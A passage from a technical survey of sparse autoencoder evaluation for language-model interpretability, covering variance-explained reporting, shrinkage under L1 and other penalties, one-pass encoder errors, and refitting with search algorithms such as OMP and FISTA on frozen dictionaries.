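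The likely reason is that reconstructing PC1 uses up active latents. A single latent pointing along PC1 would be enough, but the TopK loss does not favour it over a group of partly aligned latents. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, tokens with massive activations had about 63 of their 64 active latents at least slightly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for anything else. In Qwen, these tokens were less than 2 per cent of the total, but their average error outside PC1 was 18 times that of ordinary tokens. Bypass cut that error by 88 per cent, and two-thirds of Qwen's overall gain came from these tokens. In GPT-2, the overall gain was much smaller, and 84 per cent of it came from ordinary tokens.

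Bypass stores an extra number for each token, the strength of PC1, and this might account for part of the improvement. Delisle and Tan checked this by allowing only 63 active latents plus the PC1 strength. Qwen kept 99.4 per cent of its gain, and GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept between 68 and 80 per cent.

Whitening, which rescales the principal components before training so that their variances are more nearly equal, can lower content error while raising total FVU. In Qwen, it lowered content error by 39.4 per cent, compared with 37.6 per cent for bypass with the same number of coefficients. A researcher who selected SAEs by total FVU would reject the whitened SAE despite its having the lowest content error, because its total FVU was 2.4 times the standard value. Total FVU rose because the SAE reconstructed PC1 less precisely.

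### Location and cause

The split along PC1 is exact, but a split along a random direction would be too, so this is no evidence that PC1 is a natural unit of the model. The split requires computing every term over the same tokens and defining variance explained as a ratio of averages. With an average of per-token ratios, the weight on each part would differ from token to token, and the formula with a single $w_1$ would no longer hold.

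As with any projection, content FVU shows where the error lies but not its cause. The evidence about causes in Qwen comes from the bypass experiment, where about a third of the content error disappeared when PC1 was removed first. This suggests competition for active latents. The other two-thirds could have any of the usual causes.

### Whether the leading component matters

The model uses PC1, even though the term "content variance" implies that PC1 has no content. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1's strength on every token with its average value, the prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token in Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE that failed to reconstruct this direction would be a poor substitute for the original activation.

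A model's predictions may depend on PC1 even if PC1 carries little information about the text. In a second test, Delisle and Tan replaced PC1's strength with its average at the same token position. Llama's loss was unchanged to three decimal places, and the loss in GPT-2 and both Gemma models rose by less than 0.005. So in these models, PC1 contributes little to predictions beyond a signal that depends on position. In Qwen the loss still rose to 4.44, and in Pythia-1.4B it rose from 3.15 to 3.29. PC1 also remained dominant in both of these models without the first token. Their massive activations may occur at different positions in different texts, which an average by position cannot reproduce.

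Linear probes give similar evidence. On four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, probes averaged 86.4 per cent accuracy on Llama's full activations and the same with PC1 removed. Probes on PC1 alone reached 38 per cent. These tasks cover only a few properties of text, so other information could still lie along PC1.

The case for setting PC1 aside also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, PC1 held 5 per cent of the variance at the input, 93 per cent after layer 3 and 45 per cent after layer 10. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B it held 11 per cent, so total FVU would understate content error by a factor of at most about 1.12. A component with so small a share may be an ordinary part of what the model represents, in which case excluding it would discard part of what the SAE should explain. Reporting the error on PC1 and the error outside it separately is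 safer than dropping either.

### What to report

A figure for variance explained is interpretable only with a few other facts:

- The formula, including whether the denominator is centred, how it combines tokens and dimensions, and whether the numerator ignores a constant offset.
- The scale on which the researcher computed the errors: the original activations or a normalised version.
- The text, the length of the passages, and the treatment of first tokens, special markers and outliers.
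- The layer, the width of the SAE and its L0.
- The share of variance on PC1, with separate FVUs along PC1 and outside it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a useful simple baseline as well, because it can reconstruct an activation from its strongest components without learning a sparse dictionary. With 64 coefficients outside PC1, chosen separately for each token, PCA left 47 per cent of Qwen's content variance unexplained on a sample of training activations. The standard SAE left 32 per cent, a clear improvement but a much smaller one than you would expect from a score of 99.96 per cent.

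The next two sentences could serve as a usable report on the released Pythia-160M SAE. At layer 6, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, the SAE has a centred, pooled FVU of 0.119 on Wikipedia text in passages of 2,049 tokens, including first tokens and separators. PC1 accounts for 33 per cent of the variance, and the FVU outside PC1 is 0.178.

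## Shrinkage: activations that come out too small

The best-understood cause of shrinkage, in which latents fire too weakly, is the L1 penalty on their values.

### What the L1 penalty does to one latent

Take a feature of strength $a$, and a latent whose direction matches the feature's and is perpendicular to every other latent's. If the latent has value $z \ge 0$, its share of the training loss is

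$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z .$$

The derivative with respect to $z$ is $-2(a-z) + \lambda$, so the loss is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If the feature is weaker than $\lambda/2$, the best value is zero. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. Each latent that fires adds $\lambda^2/4$ to the squared error.

With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent fires at 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a total of 0.36. Firing at the correct value of 1 would remove the error but raise the penalty to 0.40. The penalty lowers activations by 0.2 regardless of their strength, so weak ones lose a larger fraction. A feature of strength 0.3 comes out at 0.1, and one of strength 0.15 comes out at 0.

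Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derive the same result for a loss that divides the squared error by the dimension $d$, which makes the deduction $\lambda d/2$. In their experiments $d$ was 512 and $\lambda$ was 0.002, so the predicted deduction is 0.512. The deduction doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs, because the feature's frequency multiplies both terms of the loss.

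The derivation assumes decoder directions of length 1. Without that constraint, halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its direction would halve the latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Overlap between latents changes the deduction. If two active latents have a cosine of $\rho$, the best value for each falls by $\lambda/(2(1+\rho))$. For neighbouring directions in a pentagon, which have a cosine of 0.31, the deduction is 0.15 instead of 0.20. The lasso, a regression method with the same penalty, would give these values. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes an L1-trained encoder as a one-pass approximation to the lasso, so a real SAE will follow the formulas only roughly.

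### Norm ratio and rescaling factor

Nobody knows the true feature strengths in a language model, so researchers look for shrinkage in the reconstruction. The simplest measure is the norm ratio, the average of $\lVert\hat{x}\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use a rescaling factor instead, which they call the relative reconstruction bias:

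$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x}/\gamma' - x \rVert^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}^\top x]} .$$

Multiplying every reconstruction by $1/\gamma$ gives the lowest squared error possible with a single multiplier. When $\gamma$ is 0.8, the reconstructions should be 25 per cent longer, and when it is 1, rescaling would not help.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, pointed out that the formula in an early version of the paper was wrong. It used the SAE's actual squared error in place of the error left after the best rescaling. For an activation of 1 and a reconstruction of 0.5, the old formula gave 0.58 instead of 0.5. The discrepancy shrinks quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1 (for a reconstruction of 0.9, the old formula gave 0.905). The corrected graphs supported the same conclusions.

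The norm ratio has a more basic flaw, because it falls below 1 even without shrinkage. Suppose the reconstruction is a least-squares fit, so that $\gamma = 1$. The error vector is then uncorrelated with the reconstruction, so their average squared lengths add up to the activation's. If the uncentred FVU is 0.20, the reconstruction has 80 per cent of the activation's average squared length. Its root-mean-square length is then $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894$ times the activation's, or about 10.6 per cent too small.

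The earlier example, $6e_1 + 4e_2 + 3e_3 + 2e_4$, shows the difference. When the only working latent fires at 5 instead of 6, the norm ratio is 0.62 and $\gamma$ is 5/6, or 0.83. Correcting the latent raises $\gamma$ to 1 but the norm ratio only to 0.74, because the other three components are still missing.

The rescaling factor $\gamma$ captures only the net bias, so interference can mask shrinkage. In the pentagon example, interference made the reconstruction 19 per cent too long, so $\gamma$ was 1.19. Lowering each of the three active latents by 0.12 would bring $\gamma$ to 0.997, close to the unbiased value of 1, even though the latent for the feature itself would be 12 per cent too weak.

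Uniform rescaling would reduce the squared error by $(1/\gamma - 1)^2\, \mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2$, which is often small. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the reconstructions' average squared length is 70 per cent of the activations'. The squared error is then 14.4 per cent of the activations' average squared length, and rescaling would remove 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 per cent of the error.

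Rescaling by a single multiplier can understate the error caused by shrinkage, because it cannot correct for a constant amount subtracted from every active latent. If two perpendicular features have strengths 1 and 0.3 and their latents fire at 0.8 and 0.1, the best multiplier removes only 62 per cent of the squared error. Adding 0.2 to each active latent would remove all of it.

### Rescaling trained SAEs

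Wright and Sharkey trained L1 SAEs with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. To correct the shrinkage, they gave each latent a scaling factor and continued training without the sparsity penalty. They froze the encoder in their preferred methods because training it without the penalty made far more latents fire.

Learning only the scaling factors lowered the squared error by 6.0 per cent on average. It also closed 15.6 per cent of the gap in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 8.8 and 24.1 per cent. Simply continuing the original training achieved 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. The results by layer for the version with a retrained decoder show how poorly the norm ratio predicts the gain:

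| Layer | Norm ratio before | Norm ratio after | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 12.1% |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 12.3% |

Layer 6 had almost no norm deficit and gained the most. Retraining the decoder also changes the latents' directions, so not all of these gains come from undoing shrinkage.

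In layer 5, which Wright and Sharkey examined most closely, weakly firing latents needed the largest scaling factors, as the derivation predicts (the correlation with log strength was −0.71). But frequently firing latents also needed larger factors (the correlation was 0.79), which the derivation does not predict.

Wright and Sharkey also suggest a cause of small activations unrelated to the penalty. In regression, noise in an input lowers the fitted coefficient, which is called regression dilution. Interference adds such noise to an encoder's readings. If the noise has a quarter of the signal's variance, the best coefficient is $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$, and the latent recovers on average only 80 per cent of the feature's strength. The factor $\gamma$ would not reveal this shrinkage, because 0.8 is already the least-squares choice. Wright and Sharkey expected rare features to be affected most,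 since a larger share of their latents' firing would be accidental, but they did not measure the effect separately.

### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs

The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, prevents shrinkage during training. Its encoder has one path that determines which latents are active and another that estimates their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path. The two paths share their directions but have separate scales and biases, which makes the encoder mathematically equivalent to one with a JumpReLU threshold.

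Gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ close to 1 on both a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B, while standard SAEs had a $\gamma$ below 1. On the one-layer model, the standard SAEs' $\gamma$ fell further as the penalty grew. In typical settings, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a similar splice cost, even though the standard SAEs' dictionaries were 50 per cent larger.

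Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested how much of this advantage came from correcting shrinkage. They froze a standard SAE trained on the one-layer model and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement. The rest presumably came from better encoder and decoder directions. The L1 penalty therefore seems to do more harm by worsening the directions an SAE learns than by shrinking its latents' values, and an error budget that measured this harm by correcting only the values would miss most of it.

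TopK SAEs have no penalty on activation values. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by keeping each input's active latents and the decoder fixed, then solving for the non-negative activation values that minimised the squared error. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but showed no systematic change in TopK SAEs. Refitting noticeably reduced the error of both types but closed only part of the gap between them.

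Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The SAEs had 128 latents, about four of them active at a time.

| SAE | Average change in active values | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The TopK result shows that refitting can remove errors other than shrinkage. Nearly two-thirds of the error came from the encoder setting values too high on some inputs and too low on others, with no consistent bias. The L1 SAE probably made such errors too, so its 91.2 per cent is an upper bound on the share of error due to shrinkage. These percentages are likely to be much lower on a language model, where missing features and dense structure leave errors that changing the active latents' values cannot remove.

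The JumpReLU penalty counts active latents. For a single perpendicular latent with a fixed penalty $c$ for firing, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + c$ if the latent fires and $a^2$ if it does not. The best value of $z$ is therefore $a$ when $a^2 > c$, and zero otherwise. With $c = 0.04$, features weaker than 0.2 are still set to zero, as in the L1 example, but a feature of strength 1 comes out at 1 instead of 0.8, and one of strength 0.3 comes out at 0.3 instead of 0.1.

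Some newer methods still penalise activation size but reduce the penalty for strong activations. Chaudhry and colleagues give each latent its own L1 weight, which falls as the latent's average activation rises. P-annealing replaces $z$ in the penalty with $z^p$ and lowers $p$ towards zero during training, so the penalty gets closer to a count of active latents. Addressing shrinkage this way does not prevent latents from dying. In tests on Pythia-160M in *Aligned Training* (2026), the share of live latents under p-annealing levelled off at roughly 73 per cent.

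### Norm deficits in current dictionaries

Gemma Scope's SAEs use the JumpReLU rule, so the L1 explanation doesn't apply to them. A norm deficit in one of them would not by itself be evidence of shrinkage, because a least-squares fit with an uncentred FVU of 0.19 also produces reconstructions that are 10 per cent too short. For the Gemma Scope 2 SAE that explains 88 per cent of the variance in Delisle and Tan's sample, the same calculation, applied to distances from the mean, predicts a deficit of about 6 per cent. Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations by a constant before training the original Gemma Scope SAEs, but this can't cause a deficit because the reconstructions are multiplied by the same constant. A researcher would have to compute $\gamma$ or run the refitting test to find out whether any bias remains. Engels and colleagues did find that shrinkage doesn't account for most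 of the linearly predictable part of the error in such SAEs.

Shrinkage can be severe when the training loss does not require the reconstruction to have the right length. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These SAEs generally had the lowest norm ratios of the types compared. Later layers normalise the residual stream before reading it, which largely hides the lost length, but the shortened activation still has too little weight relative to the outputs that those layers add to it.

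Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs to discourage several partly aligned latents from jointly reconstructing PC1. A latent at 60 degrees to PC1 must fire twice as strongly as one along PC1 to contribute the same amount, so the penalty favours a single latent along PC1. With the penalty, SAEs trained from different random seeds learned more similar directions. The derivation above implies that the penalty would also reintroduce some shrinkage.

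### Shrinkage caused by superposition

Superposition can make recovered features too weak even without a sparsity penalty. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE with no biases and the same weights for encoding and decoding. The true features are non-negative, independent and identically distributed, and the model stores them in groups whose directions point away from one another, such as opposite pairs or triangles. They prove that the best SAE uses the true feature directions as its dictionary.

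In their first example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The model's activation contains only the difference between the two opposing features, so it is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which means the second feature has lost four-fifths of its strength and the third is missing. The reconstruction is still exact, so this shrinkage adds nothing to the squared error, and neither $\gamma$ nor refitting could detect it.

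Their second example has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction loses a quarter of the activation's squared length. With the same dictionary, latents of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have reconstructed the activation exactly, so the squared error comes from the encoder. Even those values are each 0.3 below the true strengths, because equal strengths along the three directions cancel out.

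The theorem is less well supported than the examples because its proof shows only that the error averages zero, which does not establish a minimum. The solution is optimal for opposite pairs because it reconstructs every activation exactly. It need not be optimal for the triangle, because the theorem allows more latents than features, and four latents pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes would reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly. The proof also requires all directions within a group to overlap equally and negatively, which excludes the pentagon, where neighbouring features increase each other's readings.

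The effect depends on features in the same group being active together, and Cui and colleagues show that it disappears as the features become extremely sparse. If the two features in an opposite pair are each active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of each other, only one in 20 occurrences of a feature would coincide with its opposite. Cui and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data are consistent with this, since each latent responded to fewer features as sparsity rose. However, they measured how many features activated a latent and did not measure how much too small its value was.

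## Encoder errors: a dictionary read wrongly

An SAE with a perfect dictionary can still make errors, because its encoder selects which latents to activate and gives each one a value, or coefficient, in a single pass. In shrinkage, the coefficient errors all have the same sign. Interference causes less regular errors, both in which latents are selected and in their coefficients.

### Interference in a one-pass readout

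Suppose that $k$ features are active, each with strength 1, and that their directions are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. If the encoder projects the activation onto the direction of active feature $i$, the reading is

$$v_i^\top x = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} v_i^\top v_j .$$

Each inner product averages zero and has a variance of $1/d$, so the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(k-1)/d}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data has about 34 active features in 768 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21. A typical reading is therefore off by about a fifth of a feature's strength.

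If the encoder activates exactly the right latents, these coefficient errors produce a squared error of about $(k-1)/d$ of the activation's squared length, or 4 per cent. Selecting the right latents is harder, because the inactive ones far outnumber the active ones. If the dictionary contains all 16,384 true directions, an inactive latent's reading is pure noise, also with a standard deviation of 0.21. If the noise is roughly normal, a threshold of 0.5 lets through nearly all of the 34 active latents, but also about 140 inactive ones. A TopK encoder with $k = 34$ would select about 30 latents correctly and 4 wrongly. Solving for the best values on those 34 latents would bring the wrong ones close to zero and largely correct the others, but the missed features would still leave a squared error of about a tenth of the activation's squared length.

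A trained encoder can tilt each row of its matrix away from interfering features instead of projecting onto the decoder's directions, but it has little room to do so when there are many more features than dimensions. Suppose that every reading is correct when its feature is active alone. With $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, the squared interference between two features, averaged over all pairs, is then at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$, because the $n \times n$ matrix of readings has a rank of at most $d$. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this minimum is only 5 per cent below $1/d$, the average for random directions. An encoder can do much better only if some features occur together more often than others, because it can then concentrate on reducing interference between the pairs that occur most often.

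### The amortisation gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even when recovery is possible in principle. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- At most $K$ of the $n$ features are active at once, where $K$ is at least 2, and any combination of up to $K$ features can occur.
- The model maps the features linearly into $d$ dimensions, with $K \log(n/K) \le d < n$.
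- The map roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes (the restricted isometry property), so that a suitable algorithm can tell different codes apart.
- The encoder consists of one linear map followed by a ReLU.

The proof assumes a perfect encoder and derives a contradiction. Activating each feature alone gives one row of an $n \times n$ matrix of pre-ReLU readings. The diagonal entries must equal the features' strengths. The other entries may be zero or negative, since the ReLU removes negative values.

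When features $i$ and $j$ are active together, the new readings are the sums of the two rows, because the map is linear. The reading for feature $i$ must still equal its strength, so feature $j$ must contribute zero to it. The same holds for every pair, so all off-diagonal entries are zero and the matrix has rank $n$. But the readings all come from a $d$-dimensional activation, so the rank cannot exceed $d$, which is smaller than $n$.

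$K$ must be at least 2 because, if features only ever occurred alone, a threshold could suppress all the interference, as it did in the pentagon. The contradiction in the step with two features comes from the coefficients. That step uses only the requirement that active latents have the right values, so it also applies to JumpReLU and TopK encoders, which pass those values on unchanged. Such an encoder could select the right latents on every input and still give them the wrong coefficients, in which case refitting the coefficients would remove the whole error.

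The theorem does not establish how large the gap is or how often errors occur. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier results in which one-pass encoders recover most codes with high probability, provided that the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. Those results are compatible with the theorem, which rules out only exact recovery of every code. The theorem does not apply to algorithms that revise their estimate over several passes.

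### Testing an encoder on a frozen dictionary

On language models, researchers test SAE encoders by their effect on the squared error. The test has three steps:

1. Freeze the dictionary and measure the error with the SAE's own encoder.
2. Refit the values of the set $S$ of latents that the encoder activated on each input, as in the test for shrinkage:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \ge 0} \lVert D_S u - (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

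where $D_S$ contains the directions of those latents. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses this procedure, with no penalty and no new latents. The fall in error measures the coefficient fault.

3. Discard the encoder, select the same number of latents with a search algorithm, and fit their values. Any further fall measures the selection fault.

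The number of latents has to stay the same because extra latents would lower the error by themselves. No efficient algorithm is known that always finds the best set of $k$ latents, so a search gives only a minimum for the selection fault. Four algorithms are common:

- Matching pursuit starts with the activation minus the decoder bias. It picks the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with what remains, uses that inner product as the latent's value, subtracts the latent's contribution and repeats. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts this with TopK, which selects all its latents at once. The remainder is always perpendicular to the direction just picked, and it never grows from one step to the next, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains.
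- Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) selects latents in the same way, but after each selection it solves again for the values of all the latents selected so far. This corrects the inflated values that matching pursuit gives to overlapping latents.
- Gradient pursuit replaces OMP's full solution with a single gradient step on the selected latents' values, which takes less computation.
- FISTA adjusts all the latents' values together. It repeatedly takes a gradient step that reduces the squared error, then lowers every value by a fixed amount and sets negative results to zero. A momentum term speeds this up. Latents can switch off and on again along the way, so early mistakes are reversible.

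FISTA solves a problem with an L1 penalty, so it introduces shrinkage of its own. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) corrects this by refitting the values without the penalty after FISTA selects the latents. The penalty also determines how many latents are active, so a researcher has to tune it before comparing FISTA with an encoder at equal L0.

Refitting cannot raise the squared error, but it can move the code further from the true one. If some of the selected latents are wrong, their best-fitting values partly reproduce the contributions of features that should have been active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that, on synthetic data with 5,000 features, refitting the latents that SAEs had selected made the codes match the true ones less well.

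### Gains on language models

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements. Its SAEs have 4,096 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and encode activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. In one version, each decoder direction has 7 non-zero entries out of 512, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Mendoza-Smith froze this dictionary and selected the 64 latents in rounds, refitting all the values after each round. Selecting all 64 in one round is close to refitting the encoder's own choice, and selecting one per round is full OMP.

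| Method | Error length ÷ activation length | Squared (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's own encoder | 0.570 | 0.325 |
| 1 round of 64 latents | 0.546 | 0.298 |
| 2 rounds of 32 | 0.513 | 0.263 |
| 4 rounds of 16 | 0.489 | 0.239 |
| 16 rounds of 4 | 0.465 | 0.216 |
| 64 rounds of 1 | 0.458 | 0.210 |

One round removed about 8 per cent of the squared error and full OMP removed about 35 per cent, so roughly three-quarters of the total gain came from selecting better latents. The 8 per cent is not due to the coefficients alone, because the encoder also has a learned bias and its selection overlapped with the one-round selection by only about 82 per cent. Full OMP was 135 times slower than the encoder.

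For an ordinary SAE with unrestricted directions and a separate encoder, OMP lowered the relative error from 0.343 to 0.270, which reduced the squared error by about 38 per cent. But Mendoza-Smith trained all these SAEs on only 200,000 different tokens, and a longer training run might have produced better encoders.

The gain was much smaller in Gemma Scope, whose SAEs had far more training data. Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of different widths and an L0 near 60. They allowed as many latents on each token as the original encoder had activated. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent.

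Engels and colleagues do not specify whether these are relative percentages or percentage points. For an SAE with an FVU of 0.20, a relative fall would leave an FVU of about 0.19. A fall in percentage points would leave between 0.15 and 0.17, removing up to a quarter of the error. Elsewhere in the paper they write "absolute" when they compare FVUs in percentage points, which suggests that these percentages are relative but does not prove it. Anyone who cites the result in an error budget should mention the ambiguity.

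The nonlinear error, the part of the error vector that a linear map from the activation cannot predict, hardly changed. Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit mainly corrected simple linear errors such as shrinkage. Their chart of error sources counts only the fall in nonlinear error as encoder error, so the thin band with that label leaves out most of the improvement from gradient pursuit.

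### Swapping the dictionary as well

On synthetic data, researchers can replace the dictionary too. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from random directions, with 50 to 10,000 features. Their main comparison used 5,000 training samples, each with 10 active features of strength between 0 and 1. They withheld some combinations of features from training to test whether the methods could handle unseen combinations.

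Their main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They pair each latent with one true feature, compute the correlation between the two over many inputs, and average the correlations across pairs. A perfect code scores 1. Correlation does not depend on scale, so uniform shrinkage does not change the MCC.

For most types of SAE, the original encoder and FISTA on the same dictionary both scored between about 0.15 and 0.4. A method that alternated between running FISTA and updating its own dictionary scored 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems, but only about 0.3 with 10,000 features. FISTA on the true dictionary stayed near 0.95.

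The first comparison used a much stronger penalty for FISTA than for training the SAEs, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated it with a wide range of penalties. With 5,000 features and the best penalty, FISTA did improve on the encoders of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. The approximate scores were:

| Dictionary | One-pass encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| True | Not reported | 0.95 |

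Better inference gained 0.15, and correcting the dictionary afterwards gained another 0.55. This is good evidence that the learned dictionaries were poor. The average cosine between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35 at this scale, and correcting the lengths of the directions did not help.

The missing entry matters because the gain from each repair can depend on which is made first. If a one-pass encoder scored 0.5 on the true dictionary, for instance, correcting the dictionary first would raise the score by 0.25 and better inference would then raise it by 0.45, so the encoder would look like the larger problem.

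O'Neill and colleagues tested that combination on a smaller problem, with 16 features in 8 dimensions. Given the true dictionary, solving for each input separately gave the highest MCC, and an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the standard one. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, solving for each input on the SAE's dictionary scored about the same as the SAE's own encoder, so better inference helped only when the dictionary was correct.

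The encoder was probably also the main obstacle in one of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' own experiments, which had 100 features in 47 dimensions. The TopK SAE learned directions with an average cosine of 0.93 to the true ones. FISTA on this dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations of features, while TopK encoders scored only 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations in a related experiment of the same size. A large encoder error is plausible because the formula for equally strong features gives interference of $\sqrt{9/47} \approx 0.44$ of a feature's strength, twice as much as in the earlier example.

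The dictionary may have mattered more on larger problems because the training set was small for the number of features. With 5,000 samples and 5,000 features, 10 of them active at a time, each feature appeared in only about 10 samples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried up to 100,000 samples with 100 features, and the SAEs improved little or got worse, but more data might still have improved the dictionaries at the larger scale.

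Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on about 80 million synthetic samples, with 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions. They used a TopK variant that allows negative values. Two training runs learned similar dictionaries, with an average cosine of 0.94 between matched directions, but the encoders often activated different latents. Latents active in both runs made up 49 per cent of those active in either. When OMP replaced the encoders on the same dictionaries, this overlap rose to 91 per cent, so the encoders caused most of the disagreement.

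Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than agreement with the truth. The result also did not carry over to a language model, Pythia-160M, where the encoders of the same type of SAE overlapped by 63 per cent and OMP by only 40 per cent. An algorithm that searches harder for a good reconstruction can select latents less consistently.

### Encoders and dictionaries trained together

During training, the encoder determines which latents are active, and only those latents' directions receive updates from the reconstruction error. An encoder that selects badly can therefore produce a bad dictionary. If a researcher later freezes that dictionary and replaces the encoder with a search algorithm, the damage remains, and the budget lists it as a dictionary error. A small fall in error shows that the search algorithm found little to improve with the existing directions, but a better encoder might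 still have produced a better dictionary during training.

O'Neill and colleagues found signs of such damage in their smaller problem. Sparse coding, which solves for each code iteratively while learning the dictionary, matched the true directions about 10 per cent better than the SAE. On layer 9 of GPT-2, an encoder with a hidden layer, trained together with its own dictionary, reached a normalised squared error of 0.055 with 31 active latents, compared with 0.061 and 36 for the standard SAE.

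Nelson and colleagues trained an encoder that makes five passes, each feeding the previous code back through a learned matrix so that the reading of each active latent can be corrected for the others. This lowered the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001 on the simpler of their two synthetic datasets, and from 0.179 to 0.148, or 17 per cent, on Pythia-160M. These gains include the effects of any changes in the dictionary as well as better inference, so they are not directly comparable with gains on a frozen dictionary.

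A more powerful encoder can also fail on combinations of features that were absent from its training data. In a toy problem with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder. The encoder recovered the features almost perfectly for pairs it had seen in training, but it encoded a new pair as one of the familiar ones. Solving for each input's feature activations separately avoids this problem because the solution depends only on the input and the dictionary. A test on text similar to the training data could therefore miss encoder errors that appear when features occur in new combinations.

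A large fall in error on a frozen dictionary proves that the dictionary allowed a better reconstruction, but the algorithm may have achieved it with latents that do not match the features present. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the latents can be wrong even when the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact. The risk is greater when features are missing from the dictionary, because a search algorithm can use the remaining latents to imitate them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs trained with matching pursuit fit noise from superposition in a similar way. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), such SAEs reconstructed Gemma-2-2B activations better than one-pass SAEs, but classifiers that used only a few of their latents performed worse.

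## Good reconstruction from wrong features

Training reduces the squared error, so a latent moves towards a wrong direction if that direction gives a smaller error than the right one.

### When mixing two features lowers the loss

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give an example with two perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when active. The first feature is active alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both are active on another 40 per cent, and neither is active on the rest. The average number of active features, which they call the true L0, is therefore 1.2. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time. It has no biases, and its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder.

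With the correct dictionary, each latent points along one feature, so the SAE loses a whole feature whenever both features are active. We can tilt the first latent towards the second feature by changing the latent's direction from (1, 0) to (0.83, 0.55).

| Active features | Share of inputs | Squared error, correct latent | Squared error, tilted latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
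| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.400 | 0.154 |

The tilted latent never reconstructs an active feature exactly, but its average error is more than 60 per cent lower.

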